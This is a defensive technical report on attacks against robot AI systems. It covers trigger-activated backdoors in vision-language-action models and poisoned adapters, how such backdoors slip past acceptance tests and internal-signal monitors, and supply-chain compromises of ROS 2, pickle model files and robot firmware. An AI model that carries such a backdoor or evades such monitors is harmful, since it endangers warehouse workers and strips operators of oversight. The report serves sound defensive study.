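An attack can also try to make failure look like bad luck. Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *SILENT DRIFT*, take advantage of the fact that a VLA plans a whole chunk of actions from a single camera image. Many VLAs express each movement as a change from the current position. If a chunk contains K movements and a backdoor adds a small error δᵢ to each, the robot ends up off course by the sum

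E = δ₀ + δ₁ + … + δ₍K−1₎

An error of one millimetre per movement adds up to five centimetres over a chunk of 50 movements, enough to miss the handle of a tote. The next camera image would show the problem, but the gripper may already have closed without grasping the handle.

SilentDrift, an attack by Xu and colleagues, introduces extra motion gradually, so a monitor that looks for sudden changes in speed or acceleration would have little to detect. The trigger is a small red dot that appears in the image only when the arm is within 15 centimetres of its target. The arm narrowly misses, which a technician would probably blame on poor calibration. In simulation, with one poisoned demonstration per task, SilentDrift cut the success rates of two VLAs by about 93% each, relative to normal. Xu and colleagues did not test it on a physical robot, where friction, camera delays and the arm's inaccuracy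 might weaken or strengthen the effect.

The attack was weaker when the model received a new image after every movement, and markedly stronger when the model issued movements in chunks of just four. Shorter chunks would limit the drift, but the robot would have to run a large model more often. A separate sensor that checks the gripper's position just before it closes would catch the error whatever its cause.

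### Adapters that write ROS 2 commands

Some robots use a general language model instead of a VLA to turn typed instructions into ROS 2 commands. Developers often customise such a model with an adapter, a small file of weight adjustments loaded on top of the original. People share adapters online, and an attacker can publish a poisoned one.

Xie and Wei-Kocsis (2026), in *From Prompt to Physical Action*, made poisoned adapters for four language models, using about 500 clean examples and 300 poisoned ones for each. The victim downloads only the adapter and never sees the training data, where a reviewer would surely notice such a large share of bad examples. The trigger was the ordinary phrase "robot car", and the planted response was a left turn, whatever the user had asked for.

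Whether the attack changed the robot's movement depended on which of the model's outputs was poisoned. In one version, the trigger changed the model's plain-language plan, so that it wrote "turn left" when the user had asked it to go forward. The robot still went forward because the control software then requested a command in a fixed format, and the model produced the correct one. In the other version, the trigger changed the formatted command itself, and ROS 2 passed it on to the wheels because the format was valid. This attack succeeded 83% of the time in tests that included a simulator and a small physical car, and the models still handled over 93% of clean instructions correctly. Only a left turn counted as success, so the 83% figure measures control of the robot, though over a very simple action.

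As a defence, Xie and Wei-Kocsis had a second language model compare each instruction with the proposed command and block any mismatch. The attack success rate fell to 20%, but the delay rose from under one second to eight or nine. A warehouse could tolerate that delay at the start of a job but not when telling a robot to stop, because a base rolling at 1.5 metres a second would cover at least 12 metres in the meantime. Stop commands would therefore have to bypass the check. The method also relies on commands that a language model can read. "Turn left" clearly contradicts "go forward", but the purpose of a VLA's stream of small joint movements is much harder to infer from the numbers.

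### Why acceptance tests cannot clear a model

Buyers normally test a robot on trial tasks before paying for it. These tests can show that the robot is competent, but they are a poor way to rule out a backdoor, even a fairly common one.

Suppose the trigger appears in 1 of every 10,000 scenes and the warehouse company runs 500 independent tests. The probability that none of them includes the trigger is

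(1 − 1/10,000)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.951

so the tests would miss it about 95% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 30,000 tests. At one a minute, they would keep a robot busy day and night for three weeks.

Even this calculation overstates what the tests can detect. Five hundred attempts with the same totes in the same aisle are not independent, and may provide closer to the variety of 50. A tester who happens to include the trigger may also fail to recognise it, because a robot that succeeds 95% of the time will fail about 25 times in 500 runs, and a 26th failure would not stand out. If the backdoor needs both an object and a word, each of which appears independently in 1 of 1,000 runs, only one run in a million will activate it. The attacker can also choose a trigger that never occurs naturally, which no number of ordinary tests will reveal.

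Robots encounter far more scenes in daily operation than in testing. If a hundred robots each handle 1,000 scenes a day, a trigger present in 1 of every 10,000 scenes will appear about ten times a day. A backdoor that testing would almost certainly miss could therefore cause trouble on the first day.

Acceptance tests are still useful for estimating the risk of accidents. If 500 representative scenes produce no dangerous movement, the buyer can be about 95% confident that the true rate in such scenes is below 0.6%. This estimate doesn't apply to sabotage, because an attacker does not pick scenes at random.

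A company can reduce the risk from a trigger that never occurs naturally by controlling who enters the building and who types instructions, because somebody has to introduce such a trigger. This works less well for a robot in a shop or hospital, and even a closed warehouse handles parcels that strangers have packed and labelled.

Another reply is that backdoors tend to damage ordinary performance, which tests can measure. In tests by Fu and colleagues on a physical arm, a clean π0.5 model put all the toy strawberries into a bowl in 26 of 30 attempts, while a version with the BadVLA backdoor did so in 17 of 30 with no trigger present. A buyer who had both models would have good reason to be suspicious, but most buyers have only the suspect model and would conclude that the task is difficult. On a second task, stacking blocks, the two models scored 30 and 28, a difference that could easily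 be chance.

### Checking the model's internal signals

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can try to make it harmless by altering every input slightly, but this has not worked well. Fu and colleagues found that compressing the camera images or adding noise left the attack success rates of both BadVLA and INFUSE at 100%. Li and colleagues added a sentence to each instruction telling the model to perform only normal tasks. This stopped BackdoorVLA completely but also kept the robot from completing any legitimate task.

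Another approach is to monitor the model's internal signals as the robot works. TrustVLA, the defence that Fu and colleagues developed, does this in three steps:

1. It calculates how uncertain the model is about each patch of the image at each layer. In normal runs the uncertainty varies across the scene, but the triggers of BadVLA and INFUSE make it almost uniform. TrustVLA combines several such measurements into a score R and investigates if R exceeds a threshold τ, which the defender sets using clean runs.
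2. It looks for the cause by temporarily covering small areas of the image, each at most about 6% of the total. If covering an area brings R back to τ or below, TrustVLA treats that area as the trigger.
3. It paints over the area to match the surroundings and gives the repaired image to the model, so the robot can carry on. If no area brings the score down, the robot goes into a safe mode.

In simulation, TrustVLA cut the average attack success rate from 100% to 7.0% for BadVLA and to 2.2% for INFUSE, with hardly any loss of ordinary performance. It detected 1,989 of 2,000 BadVLA runs and all 2,000 INFUSE runs. It raised no false alarms in 2,000 clean runs for either attack, which suggests a false-alarm rate below about 1.5 per 1,000 runs in similar conditions.

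On the physical arm, a purple block used as the trigger reduced the backdoored model to one success in 30 on each task. With TrustVLA, the model succeeded 15 times with the strawberries and 24 times with the blocks, close to the 17 and 28 it managed without the trigger. The defence therefore undid most of the harm from the trigger, but it could not restore the performance the model had lost to the backdoor itself.

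A user needs clean runs to set the threshold, and having too few raises the false-alarm rate. In a separate test on stored measurements, that rate was 17.2% with five clean samples and 2.5% with forty.

### Unfamiliar tasks and false stops

A detector trained on normal runs may mistake a new task for an attack. *TMT* examines this problem with a detector that checks whether the signals entering the main network resemble those from normal runs, and whether each layer's output follows from the previous layer's in the usual way. Either check can raise an alarm. The researchers trained the detector on normal runs of three LIBERO-10 tasks and tested it on tasks not included in that training. They then repeated the experiment with normal runs from all the tasks available for training.

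The attacks were BadVLA, GoBA (which makes the robot handle the wrong object) and DropVLA (which opens the gripper).

| Attack | Triggered runs detected, new tasks | False alarms per 1,000 normal runs, new tasks | Triggered runs detected, familiar tasks | False alarms per 1,000 normal runs, familiar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100% | 5.7 | 100% | 16 |
| GoBA | 83.43% | 85.7 | 95.4% | 6 |
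| DropVLA | 73.6% | 0 | 100% | 12.5 |

In the GoBA test, the detector had a false-alarm rate of 8.57%. If the warehouse's robots complete 10,000 runs a day and one run contains a trigger, the detector would raise about 857 false alarms that day and have an 83% chance of catching the real attack. Each false alarm would cause an unnecessary stop if the robots stop at every alarm. Staff who had to deal with roughly a thousand false alarms for each attack caught would probably soon switch the detector off.

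The familiar-task results are more encouraging for a warehouse, which usually knows in advance what its robots will do. It could record normal runs of every task and might then expect 6 to 16 false alarms per 1,000 runs. At 10,000 runs a day, that is still 60 to 160 false alarms daily, and each new product or rearranged shelf might require more recordings.

The new-task results come from a detector that has already encountered the attack. TMT's comparison between layers concentrates on one pair of neighbouring layers, which it selects after catching a suspicious run on a familiar task. For GoBA, this comparison made nearly all the detections on new tasks, since the check on incoming signals caught only 0.57% of triggered runs. A warehouse whose first triggered run came during an unfamiliar task would therefore have less protection than the table implies.

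Detection can also come too late. On new tasks, the alarm for DropVLA came an average of 5.68 model queries after the trigger. At three queries a second, that is nearly two seconds, and a gripper can open in a small fraction of that time. The robot would already have dropped the crate, though the alarm might prevent the next mistake.

TrustVLA did much worse in this comparison than in its own paper. It still detected every BadVLA run, but on new tasks it caught only 18% of GoBA runs and 0.4% of DropVLA runs, and it raised false alarms in about half of the normal runs in the GoBA test. The new tasks were not the only cause, since it caught just 18.6% of GoBA runs even when it had data from every task. BadVLA disrupts the model, while GoBA produces a smooth, competent movement towards the wrong object, so a detector that looks for signs of disruption may miss it. The results warrant some caution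 because the developers of a competing detector ran the comparison and describe it as post-hoc. Even so, a buyer should not assume that a detector tested on two attacks will detect a third.

In its own test on a physical arm, TMT caught every GoBA run on two new tasks and raised no false alarms. In these tasks, an eggplant on the table made the robot pick up a knife instead of a carrot. An older, simpler method called RND did equally well, so the test was too easy to show which detector is better.

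### Limits of the available defences

The most serious uncertainty is how well these detectors would work against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the backdoor to evade it. In a small test, Fu and colleagues retrained BadVLA with a penalty for producing unusual internal signals, at two strengths, and ran 50 triggered episodes for each. TrustVLA detected all of them, and the remaining ASR was at most 6.3%. Fu and colleagues argue that evasion is difficult because the attacker has to keep the signals normal, avoid leaving any small area that gives the trigger away, preserve ordinary performance and still make the robot fail. That is plausible, but two settings on one group of tasks are a weak test. A real attacker could download the detector and train against it for months. Fu and colleagues exclude such attackers from their claims, along with triggers that are not visual.

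Both detectors also need access to the model's internal signals. The warehouse company has this access because it downloaded the weights and runs them on its own computer. A customer who buys a finished robot with a locked computer, or one whose model runs in the maker's cloud, would have to rely on the maker to run the detector. This is reasonable if the customer is worried that someone deceived the maker, but it offers little reassurance if the customer suspects the maker itself.

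Removing a backdoor would be better than monitoring it indefinitely. *TMT* describes a promising removal method called purification. The method runs the backdoored model in a normal scene and repeats the same movements in a copy of the scene that contains the trigger. It then trains a new copy of the model to respond to both scenes with the normal actions. Across the three attacks, the model's success rate in triggered runs rose from almost zero to between 92.2% and 95.5%, and its ordinary performance changed by no more than 2.2 percentage points.

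This purification method needs examples of the trigger. A company that already knows the trigger has solved the hardest part of the problem and could replace the checkpoint instead. The method would be most useful after an incident, for a company that had spent months fine-tuning a model and did not want to start again. It would probably miss a second trigger that nobody had found.

### Evidence from deployed robots

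Researchers made all the backdoors described here to study them. None of their papers reports finding one in a robot a customer was using, so the danger to working robots is still inferred from experiments.

The lack of reported cases is only mildly reassuring, because few owners could detect one. If a robot's arm drifted or dropped a crate, a technician would probably blame poor calibration or a weak grip, adjust the hardware and close the report. To tell a backdoor from a hardware fault, an owner would need to keep the exact checkpoint in use at the time of each serious failure, along with the camera images, instructions and joint positions. Investigators could then rerun the same scene through the model, removing one object or word at a time to see whether the behaviour returned to normal.

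## Robotics libraries and model files that run code

A backdoored checkpoint can harm the warehouse company only through the movements it produces. A tampered software library can do more because it runs code. It might copy passwords, replace the checkpoint or send its own commands to the wheels. Some model files can do the same as soon as somebody opens them.

### From source code to the robot

Suppose the robot needs a ROS 2 driver for its laser scanner. The driver's maintainers keep the source code in a public repository, usually on GitHub. The ROS project's build server, called the "build farm", compiles each release into an installable package, signs it, and publishes it in a registry, a public store from which robots download software. The robot's package manager checks the signature and installs the driver, along with any other packages it depends on.

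An attacker can enter at any of these stages.

| Stage | Way in | Why it can go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Source repository | Stealing a maintainer's account | The change looks like the maintainer's own work |
| Dependencies | Hijacking a library that the driver uses | The driver's own code has not changed |
| Build server | Altering the package during the build | The public source code is still clean |
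| Registry | Publishing a package under a look-alike name | The name is plausible and the package installs normally |

Signature checks are little help in any of these cases. In the first three, the package was altered before it was signed, so it reaches the robot with a valid signature. A look-alike is a separate package, so it isn't checked against the genuine package's signature.

The 2022 torchtriton package belongs in the last row. For the second row, *Supply Chain Exploitation of Secure ROS 2 Systems* (Sakib, Martinez and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2024 backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool that much Linux software relies on.

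Many robot developers also use software from outside the official ROS channels. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) reports 4,429 ROS-related Docker images, which are ready-made bundles of software. The main verified publishers accounted for 89.8% of the 74.7 million downloads, and about 4,400 images from other publishers accounted for the remaining 7.6 million. Download counts can overstate the number of users, because an automated test system may fetch the same image thousands of times. The paper also reports 5,322 ROS-related GitHub repositories with 3,636 owners. Only 76 of the repositories were official. Few people are likely to have reviewed most of the unofficial software, though it is not necessarily malicious.

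### The break-in at the ROS build farm

In 2019, an intruder broke into the server that built packages for ROS 1, the predecessor of ROS 2. According to *Security issue on ROS build farm*, a forum post by the maintainer gerkey, the intruder probably used a flaw in a plugin for Jenkins, the program that ran the builds. The intruder gained enough access to reach the private key used to sign packages and to publish packages in the public registry.

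The maintainers found no sign that anyone had done either. They thought the intruder probably just wanted the server's computing power, but they did not expect to ever rule out tampering completely, so they set up a new build farm with a new signing key and rebuilt every package for four versions of ROS. They moved packages for older, unsupported versions to an archive without rebuilding them and told users to judge the risk themselves.

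ROS 2 packages used the same signing key. Open Robotics' *Key rotation for ROS 2 apt repositories* announced a new key for them too, but the maintainers believed the packages were intact and left them unchanged. Users had to switch keys by hand. CNCF TAG Security's *Security issue on ROS build farm* adds that people who had built their own Docker images or automated tests had to update those as well. A robot whose owner never removed the old key would still have accepted packages signed with it.

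The supplier was compromised, but no one reported a planted package or an affected robot, so any compromise of its customers is unconfirmed. Doubt remained because there was no independent copy to compare with the published packages. Sakib and colleagues recommend reproducible builds, which would provide such a copy. Two separate servers build the same source code and should produce identical files, so an attacker would have to alter both servers in the same way to avoid detection.

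### What installed code is allowed to do

Installing a ROS package on Linux normally requires root privileges, which give full control of the computer, and the package can include installation scripts that run with those privileges. After installation, a library has the same privileges as the program that loads it. On the warehouse robot, that program may need access to the cameras, the network and the motor controllers, so the library can use them too.

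An attacker doesn't need root access to do harm, because a tampered driver that has permission to control the wheels can send them harmful commands. Giving each program its own user account, with access only to the devices it needs, would limit the damage, though it takes more work than running everything under one account.

The computers that run large models are also attractive targets. The security company Resecurity, cited by The Hacker News (2026), points out that AI inference services often have elevated privileges and can reach internal networks, datasets and expensive hardware. An intruder with this access could alter the next checkpoint before any robot receives it.

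### ROS 2's optional security

ROS 2 lets any program that can reach the robot's network read and send messages unless ROS 2's security features are switched on. ROS 2 carries these messages over DDS, an industry standard for exchanging data, and DDS has an optional security extension. *SROS2* (2022) describes the tools that set up that extension.

The tools give each program, or group of programs, an identity made up of a private key and a certificate. A program or group with its own identity is called an enclave. Another key, created by the robot's developer, serves as the certificate authority and signs the certificates so that other programs can check them. A signed permissions file lists the channels each enclave may read or write. For example, the camera program might be allowed to publish images but not wheel commands. By default, the tools also encrypt all DDS traffic.

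All of this material goes into a folder called the keystore. The ROS 2 guide *Understanding the security keystore* explains that the folder includes the certificate authority's private key, which signs both identities and permissions. The authority's certificate is valid for ten years, and the guide tells developers to protect the private key and back it up securely.

Many robots probably run without these protections. Sakib and colleagues cite research in which developers set them up incorrectly or turned them off because encryption slowed messages down. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) summarises a 2022 study that also found weaknesses in the design, which let a participant keep access without authorisation while the security features were on. In *ROS 2 Robotic Systems Threat Model*, the project's official list of threats, still in draft, Moulard, Hortala and colleagues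 (2019) warn that countering every listed attack would not guarantee a secure robot.

### Stealing the keys from a secured car

Sakib and colleagues tested what happens when the security tools themselves are malicious. They used a Quanser QCar2, a small self-driving research car, running ROS 2 Humble with identities, permissions and encryption switched on. The car used a camera to recognise four stop signs along its route.

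The researchers took the role of a third-party software distributor and made an altered package of the ROS 2 security tools. Its commands looked and worked as usual, but when the developer used them to create a keystore, they also copied the new keys, certificates and permissions and sent them to the attacker. They disguised the stolen data as DNS queries, the routine lookups computers use to find network addresses. The altered tools needed no more privileges than the developer already had.

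Before the attacker stole the keystore, their computer could not see any of the car's protected channels, even on the same network. With the keystore, it joined as a legitimate participant and sent false messages 60 times a second.

| False message | What the car did |
|---|---|
| No throttle | Stopped although the path was clear |
| Full throttle | Accelerated suddenly and crashed |
| Sharp steering | Turned abruptly and left its route |
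| A stop sign very close ahead | Braked before reaching the real sign |
| A stop sign five metres away when the real one was much closer | Failed to stop |

The false messages worked partly because ROS 2 allows several programs to publish on one channel. If the genuine program sends r messages a second and the attacker sends 60, the attacker's share is 60 / (60 + r). If r is 20, for example, three-quarters of the messages would be false, and the control program would treat them the same as the genuine ones.

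This experiment is better evidence of what stolen keys can do than of how easily somebody could steal them. The researchers tried each false message only once, so there are no success rates. They arranged for the victim to install the package and did not try to get it into the official registry. The car's network had no internet connection, so they put the computer that received the keys on the same private network. A real attacker would have needed control of a machine on that network or a way to send the keys out of it. Keys created on an ordinary internet-connected laptop might be easier to steal, but the experiment did not test that.

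Sakib and colleagues believe they are the first to study a supply-chain attack on ROS 2's security tools. That is plausible, since Liu and colleagues list middleware such as ROS 2 among the less studied parts of AI-driven robots.

### Why encryption did not help

Encryption protects a message as it travels between programs, but both programs handle it unencrypted, so malicious code inside either one can read or change it. *Credential Masquerading and OpenSSL Spy* (2019) demonstrates such an attack, which required no stolen keys. The researchers replaced OpenSSL, the library that did the encryption for ROS 2, with an altered copy. The programs appeared to exchange secure messages as usual, while the altered library captured information from them on the victim's machine.

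If the tampered library is part of the warehouse robot's control program, the attacker doesn't need to join the network. The library can send wheel commands under the program's own identity, and every other program will accept them as genuine. Narrow permissions would still help if the tampered part were the camera driver, because it could send false images but could not command the wheels directly.

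A thief who steals the whole keystore doesn't face even that limit, because the certificate authority's private key can be used to create new identities with any permissions. Replacing one program's certificate would not shut the thief out, so the company would have to create a new keystore and install new keys on every robot that trusted the old one. It would be safer to create the keys on a separate offline computer, with carefully checked software, and never copy the authority's private key to a robot.

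Robots can also check whether messages are physically plausible, as Sakib and colleagues suggest. If a stop sign's reported distance jumps from one metre to five within a fraction of a second, the message is suspicious regardless of which program sent it. This check would miss a malicious command to turn left at a moment when the robot might plausibly do so anyway. An alarm triggered when a second program starts publishing on a channel meant for one would catch the QCar2 attack, but not malicious code inside the original program.

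### Model files that run instructions

A downloaded model can have a backdoor in its weights, and its file can also run a program on the computer that opens it, even if the robot never moves. Gong and colleagues make a similar distinction in their classification, putting a backdoored checkpoint in the foundation-model layer and the altered ROS 2 security package in the supporting-software layer.

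The second danger usually comes from pickle, a file format built into Python. Pickle can save almost any Python object, including a model or its settings. Because these objects vary so much, a pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding them as well as data. One kind of instruction makes Python call a named function with particular inputs. Legitimate files use it to recreate objects, but an attacker can name a function that runs a system command instead. Python carries out the instructions while loading the file, so checking the object afterwards is too late. Python's documentation, quoted in SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-25874*, contains a warning to unpickle only trusted data.

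Code in a malicious model file can also tamper with the model itself instead of attacking the computer. Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024) demonstrates this technique, called Sleepy Pickle. The change happens as the file loads, so a company that inspected only the weights stored in the file might find nothing wrong.

Safetensors, a format created by the AI company Hugging Face, removes this route by storing only arrays of numbers and a short description of them. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so a program reading a safetensors file only copies the numbers into memory, unless the program has a bug.

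The safetensors format doesn't check whether the weights are safe, so a backdoored checkpoint works just as well in safetensors as in pickle. It also doesn't protect against other files in the same download. A new kind of model often needs its own Python code, and running that code carries the same risk as installing any other package. Converting an old pickle file to safetensors doesn't remove all the risk either, because somebody has to open the pickle file first. Code in that file can change the weights as it loads, and the conversion will then save the changed weights. The warehouse company should do such conversions on an isolated computer or, better, get a safetensors file from the original publisher.

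### Unsafe loading in LeRobot and NVIDIA's software

Pickle is also dangerous when programs use it to exchange data over a network. LeRobot, the robot-learning library, used pickle this way in a feature for robots that cannot carry a powerful computer. As Hugging Face's *Asynchronous Robot Inference* explains, a program on the robot sends observations to a "policy server", which runs the model and returns chunks of actions. The robot keeps moving while the server computes the next chunk, which roughly halves task time.

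MITRE's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* (2026), the official record of CVE-2026-25874, reports that in LeRobot versions up to 0.5.1, the policy server and the robot exchanged pickled data with no login or encryption. Anyone who could reach the server over the network could run commands on it. According to SecureLayer7, a malicious server could also run code on any robot that connected to it. The record lists the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10.

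It is unclear how many servers were exposed. The example servers in Hugging Face's tutorial *Asynchronous Inference* accept connections only from the same machine. But the tutorial also covers connecting over a network, and it contains no security warning.

Nobody planted this flaw. The Hacker News reports that a researcher using the name chenpinji told LeRobot's maintainers about it in December 2025. They acknowledged the risk in January 2026 and explained that secure deployment had not been a strong focus because LeRobot had mainly been a research tool. Valentin Lobstein of the security company VulnCheck found the flaw independently and published details in April. He pointed out that the code contained comments that made a security scanner ignore its use of pickle, and that Hugging Face had created safetensors to avoid this problem.

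SecureLayer7 describes a proposed fix that replaces pickle with safetensors for arrays of numbers and JSON, a plain data format, for everything else. VulnCheck's advisory of the same title listed a fix as planned for version 0.6.0. Hugging Face released that version in July 2026, but its announcement, *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026), does not mention the flaw. Owners should confirm that the server no longer loads pickled data before relying on the upgrade, and keep the server off shared networks either way.

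Similar flaws have affected the software that accompanies GR00T, NVIDIA's family of robot-control models. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Isaac-GR00T TorchSerializer Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes one that let an attacker run code as root without logging in. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Isaac-GR00T secure_server Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2025), published the same day in August, describes a server function that failed to check who was connecting.

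The day after those advisories appeared, the same researcher reported another unsafe-loading flaw in the same component. Zero Day Initiative published it in December 2025 under the same title as the first. The timing suggests NVIDIA's first fix was incomplete, although the advisories do not explain how the two flaws are related.

Zero Day Initiative scored the December flaw's severity at 9.8, assuming that an attacker can reach it over a network. A bulletin from the UAE Cyber Security Council gives it 7.8. The higher score is the sensible one to act on for a GR00T server that other computers can reach.

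The table lists these flaws with two others in NVIDIA software. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-33210* (2025) covers Isaac Lab, a framework for training robots in simulation, and Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA NeMo Framework Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) covers NeMo, a general AI framework.

| Software | Affected versions | How the harmful data arrives | Evidence of attacks |
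|---|---|---|---|
| LeRobot | Up to 0.5.1 | Over the network | Working demonstration only, as of April 2026 |
| GR00T N1 | Before the August 2025 fix | Over the network | None known, as of August 2025 |
| GR00T N1.5 | Before the fix announced in December 2025 | Over the network | None reported |
| Isaac Lab | Before 2.3.0 | Not specified | None reported |
| NeMo | Before the fix announced in July 2026 | In a checkpoint or web page that a user opens | None reported |

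The evidence for the first two rows comes from assessments by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, in the MITRE record and in GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database. For Isaac Lab, heise online's *Security gaps* likewise found no signs of attacks. All five flaws were accidental, and none of the advisories reports an affected robot. Only the NeMo flaw involves a downloaded model file, the danger a checkpoint buyer might expect. In LeRobot and GR00T, the software that served a checkpoint could have exposed a company even if the checkpoint was clean.

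### Pinning versions

Even a small chance of compromise in each package adds up when a robot uses hundreds of them. If each of n packages independently has a probability p of being hijacked in a year, the chance that at least one is hijacked is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 300 packages and an illustrative p of 1 in 10,000, the probability is about 3%. Cutting the packages to 180 lowers it to about 1.8%. LeRobot 0.6.0 has roughly 40% fewer basic dependencies than before. Hugging Face made this change to lighten the installation, but it should also help security.

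Developers can also reduce the risk by pinning, which means specifying the exact version of each package, often in a lock file that records a hash of each download. If an attacker hijacks a library and publishes a new version, a robot pinned to an older version will not install it automatically. This gives other people time to discover the problem. Pinning doesn't help if the pinned version was already malicious.

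LeRobot now has a lock file, which Hugging Face uses for its own testing, Docker images and development. Pip, Python's standard installer, doesn't use that file when it installs LeRobot. It installs any versions that meet LeRobot's general requirements, so the warehouse company would need its own lock file. That file would also need to cover plugins, because LeRobot lets outside packages add support for robots, cameras and models, and some of these packages register themselves once installed. A look-alike plugin might therefore start working without anyone naming it in the robot's code.

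But pinning also preserves old flaws. LeRobot 0.6.0 dropped support for GR00T N1.5, and Hugging Face told people who still needed that model to pin version 0.5.1, which has the unsafe policy server. A company could keep the old version and run the model on the robot's own computer, with the policy server switched off. If the robot cannot carry a powerful enough computer, the company would itself have to apply the fix to the old version, or put the robot and server on a private network that nothing else can reach.

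## Firmware, updates and the supplier's remote access

The warehouse company can pin the software it installs itself, but the robot maker usually decides what firmware the robot runs and when it changes. The maker may also collect data from the robot or keep remote access to it. Most public evidence about these arrangements concerns Unitree, a Chinese company that makes robot dogs and humanoids. Researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are affordable and easy to buy, as the robot-security specialist Víctor Mayoral-Vilches explains in IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). The number of flaws they have found is therefore a poor guide to how secure Unitree's robots are compared with its rivals'.

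### Secure boot

A robot's computer starts in stages. A small program built into the processor loads a bootloader, the bootloader loads the core of the operating system, and the operating system starts the programs that run the robot. In secure boot, each stage checks the next one's signature before starting it. Stage i starts stage i + 1 only if

Verify(K, Sᵢ₊₁, σᵢ₊₁) = true

where Sᵢ₊₁ is the next stage's software, σᵢ₊₁ is its signature and K is a public key that stage i trusts. Nothing comes before the first program to check it, so it has to be one that nobody can rewrite. Chip makers put it in read-only memory, and the robot maker permanently records its own public key, or a hash of that key, in the processor.

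If an attacker replaces the bootloader, the robot won't start. But a robot may check its operating system and still load startup scripts, settings and downloaded files that no earlier stage has verified. The warehouse company's fine-tuned VLA would probably be one of these unverified files, because the robot maker never saw it and could not have signed it.

Secure boot also doesn't protect against mistakes in genuine software. A program with a serious flaw passes every check at startup, and an attacker can take it over once it is running. Restarting the robot would then remove the attacker, unless they had altered a file that the chain doesn't cover.

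### From the build server to the robot

Suppose the robot maker fixes a fault in the warehouse robot's braking software. A typical update would travel as follows:

1. Developers change the source code, and a build server turns it into a firmware image, a single file that contains the new software.
2. A signing system computes the image's hash and signs it with the maker's secret key.
3. The maker puts the image and its signature on a download server.
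4. The robot contacts the server, finds the new version and downloads it.
5. The robot checks the signature with a public key it already holds, and discards the image if the check fails.
6. The robot writes the image to a spare part of its storage and restarts from there. If the new version doesn't start properly, the robot goes back to the old one.

As with ROS packages, the check in step 5 catches only changes made after signing.

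| What the attacker controls | Does the signature check stop a harmful update? | What else could help |
|---|---|---|
| The network or download server | Yes, because the attacker cannot sign an altered image | A way to notice that updates have stopped arriving |
| The signing key | No | Requiring several keys, and a safe way to replace them |
| The build server | No, because the maker signs the altered image itself | A second, independent build to compare |
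| The maker | No | The owner's approval before installation, and limits on what the robot can reach |

The case in the last row is the hardest for a buyer to handle, because a dishonest maker can properly build and sign an update that does something the owner would never accept. Delaying each update can help, as pinning does for packages, but it also delays urgent fixes.

### Old versions and separate signing keys

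A firmware image's signature remains valid after somebody finds a flaw in the image. An attacker who can offer the robot an old image may be able to bring back a flaw that the maker has already fixed, which is called a rollback attack. The usual defence is a minimum version number, v_min, kept in a hardware counter that can only increase. The robot installs version v only if v ≥ v_min, and the maker raises v_min once it is confident in the new release. If the maker raises it too early, the robot can't go back to the previous version when an update turns out to be faulty.

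Old firmware can still be useful to an attacker, and security researchers sometimes use it deliberately. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes using tools made by an online community to install version 1.1.7 on a Unitree Go2 robot dog. Version 1.1.11 already existed, but Laflamme chose the older one because it had a known flaw that let him log in. He owned the robot and had physical access to it, so this does not show that a stranger could do the same remotely.

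The Update Framework (TUF) is an open design for update systems that reduces the damage from a stolen key by splitting signing into four roles. The root role lists which keys the other roles may use, and its own keys normally stay offline. The targets role signs the list of approved files and their hashes. The snapshot role signs a record of which lists belong together, so an attacker can't combine old and new ones. The timestamp role signs a short-lived statement of which snapshot is the latest. If that statement expires without a replacement, the robot can detect that someone may be withholding updates.

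The timestamp key has to be online because the system uses it constantly, and it is therefore the easiest to steal. A thief who has only that key can hide new updates for a while but cannot approve a harmful image. For the important roles, TUF can also require signatures from several keys. If a thief has an independent 1% chance of getting each of three keys, and the robot requires any two, the chance of a successful theft is

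3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 0.03%, compared with 1% for a single key. The benefit largely disappears if all three keys are on the same computer.

Uptane adapts TUF for cars, which resemble robots in having many small computers from different suppliers. Its image repository lists all approved firmware in metadata signed mainly with offline keys. Its online director repository provides signed instructions specifying which image each computer in a particular vehicle should install. A computer that does the full check installs an image only if its details match in both repositories, so someone who breaks into the director can select the wrong approved image but can't add a new one. Very small computers may check only the director's signature and rely on the vehicle's main computer for the other checks.

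Neither system protects an owner from a maker that controls all the keys. Neither would have stopped attacks using the Unitree flaws described below, because none of those attacks required a forged update.

### The remote-access service in the Go1

In March 2025, the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published evidence that Unitree's Go1 robot dog contained a remote-access service called CloudSail. The service started when the robot booted and opened a tunnel that could pass through the owner's firewall. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), a disclosure from a hacker group in Austin, Texas, reports that anyone with a valid access key could take complete control of the robot and use it to reach other machines on the same network. Unitree had not documented the service or given owners a way to refuse it.

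Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports that a public web interface showed where Go1 robots were. If a robot was online, visitors could watch its camera feed without logging in.

AHA! scored the flaw's severity at 6.1 out of 10, partly because an attacker needed the key, although press reports called the flaw critical. MITRE's *CVE-2025-2894* (2025) lists one affected firmware version, whose label begins 2022_05_11.

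Unitree cancelled the known key two days after the researchers published their findings, but nearly 16 months after somebody had raised the suspicion publicly in December 2023. Cancelling the key left the service on the robots, so Unitree could reopen the tunnel by issuing a new key. AHA! therefore advises owners to disable the service. heise online's *Security vulnerabilities in robot dog Unitree Go1 enable takeover* adds that the robot's computer has a widely known default password. Some of the robot's own scripts appear to depend on that password, so changing it may break them.

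### The Bluetooth flaw of September 2025

Makris and Finisterre disclosed a second problem, which they named UniPwn, on 20 September 2025. It affected the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids, and a later account adds the R1. These robots use Bluetooth to receive the name and password of the owner's Wi-Fi network. The messages were encrypted, but every robot used the same keys, which Makris had published in July. The robots also did not check the text they received, so an attacker within Bluetooth range could disguise commands as Wi-Fi settings and have the robots run them with root privileges.

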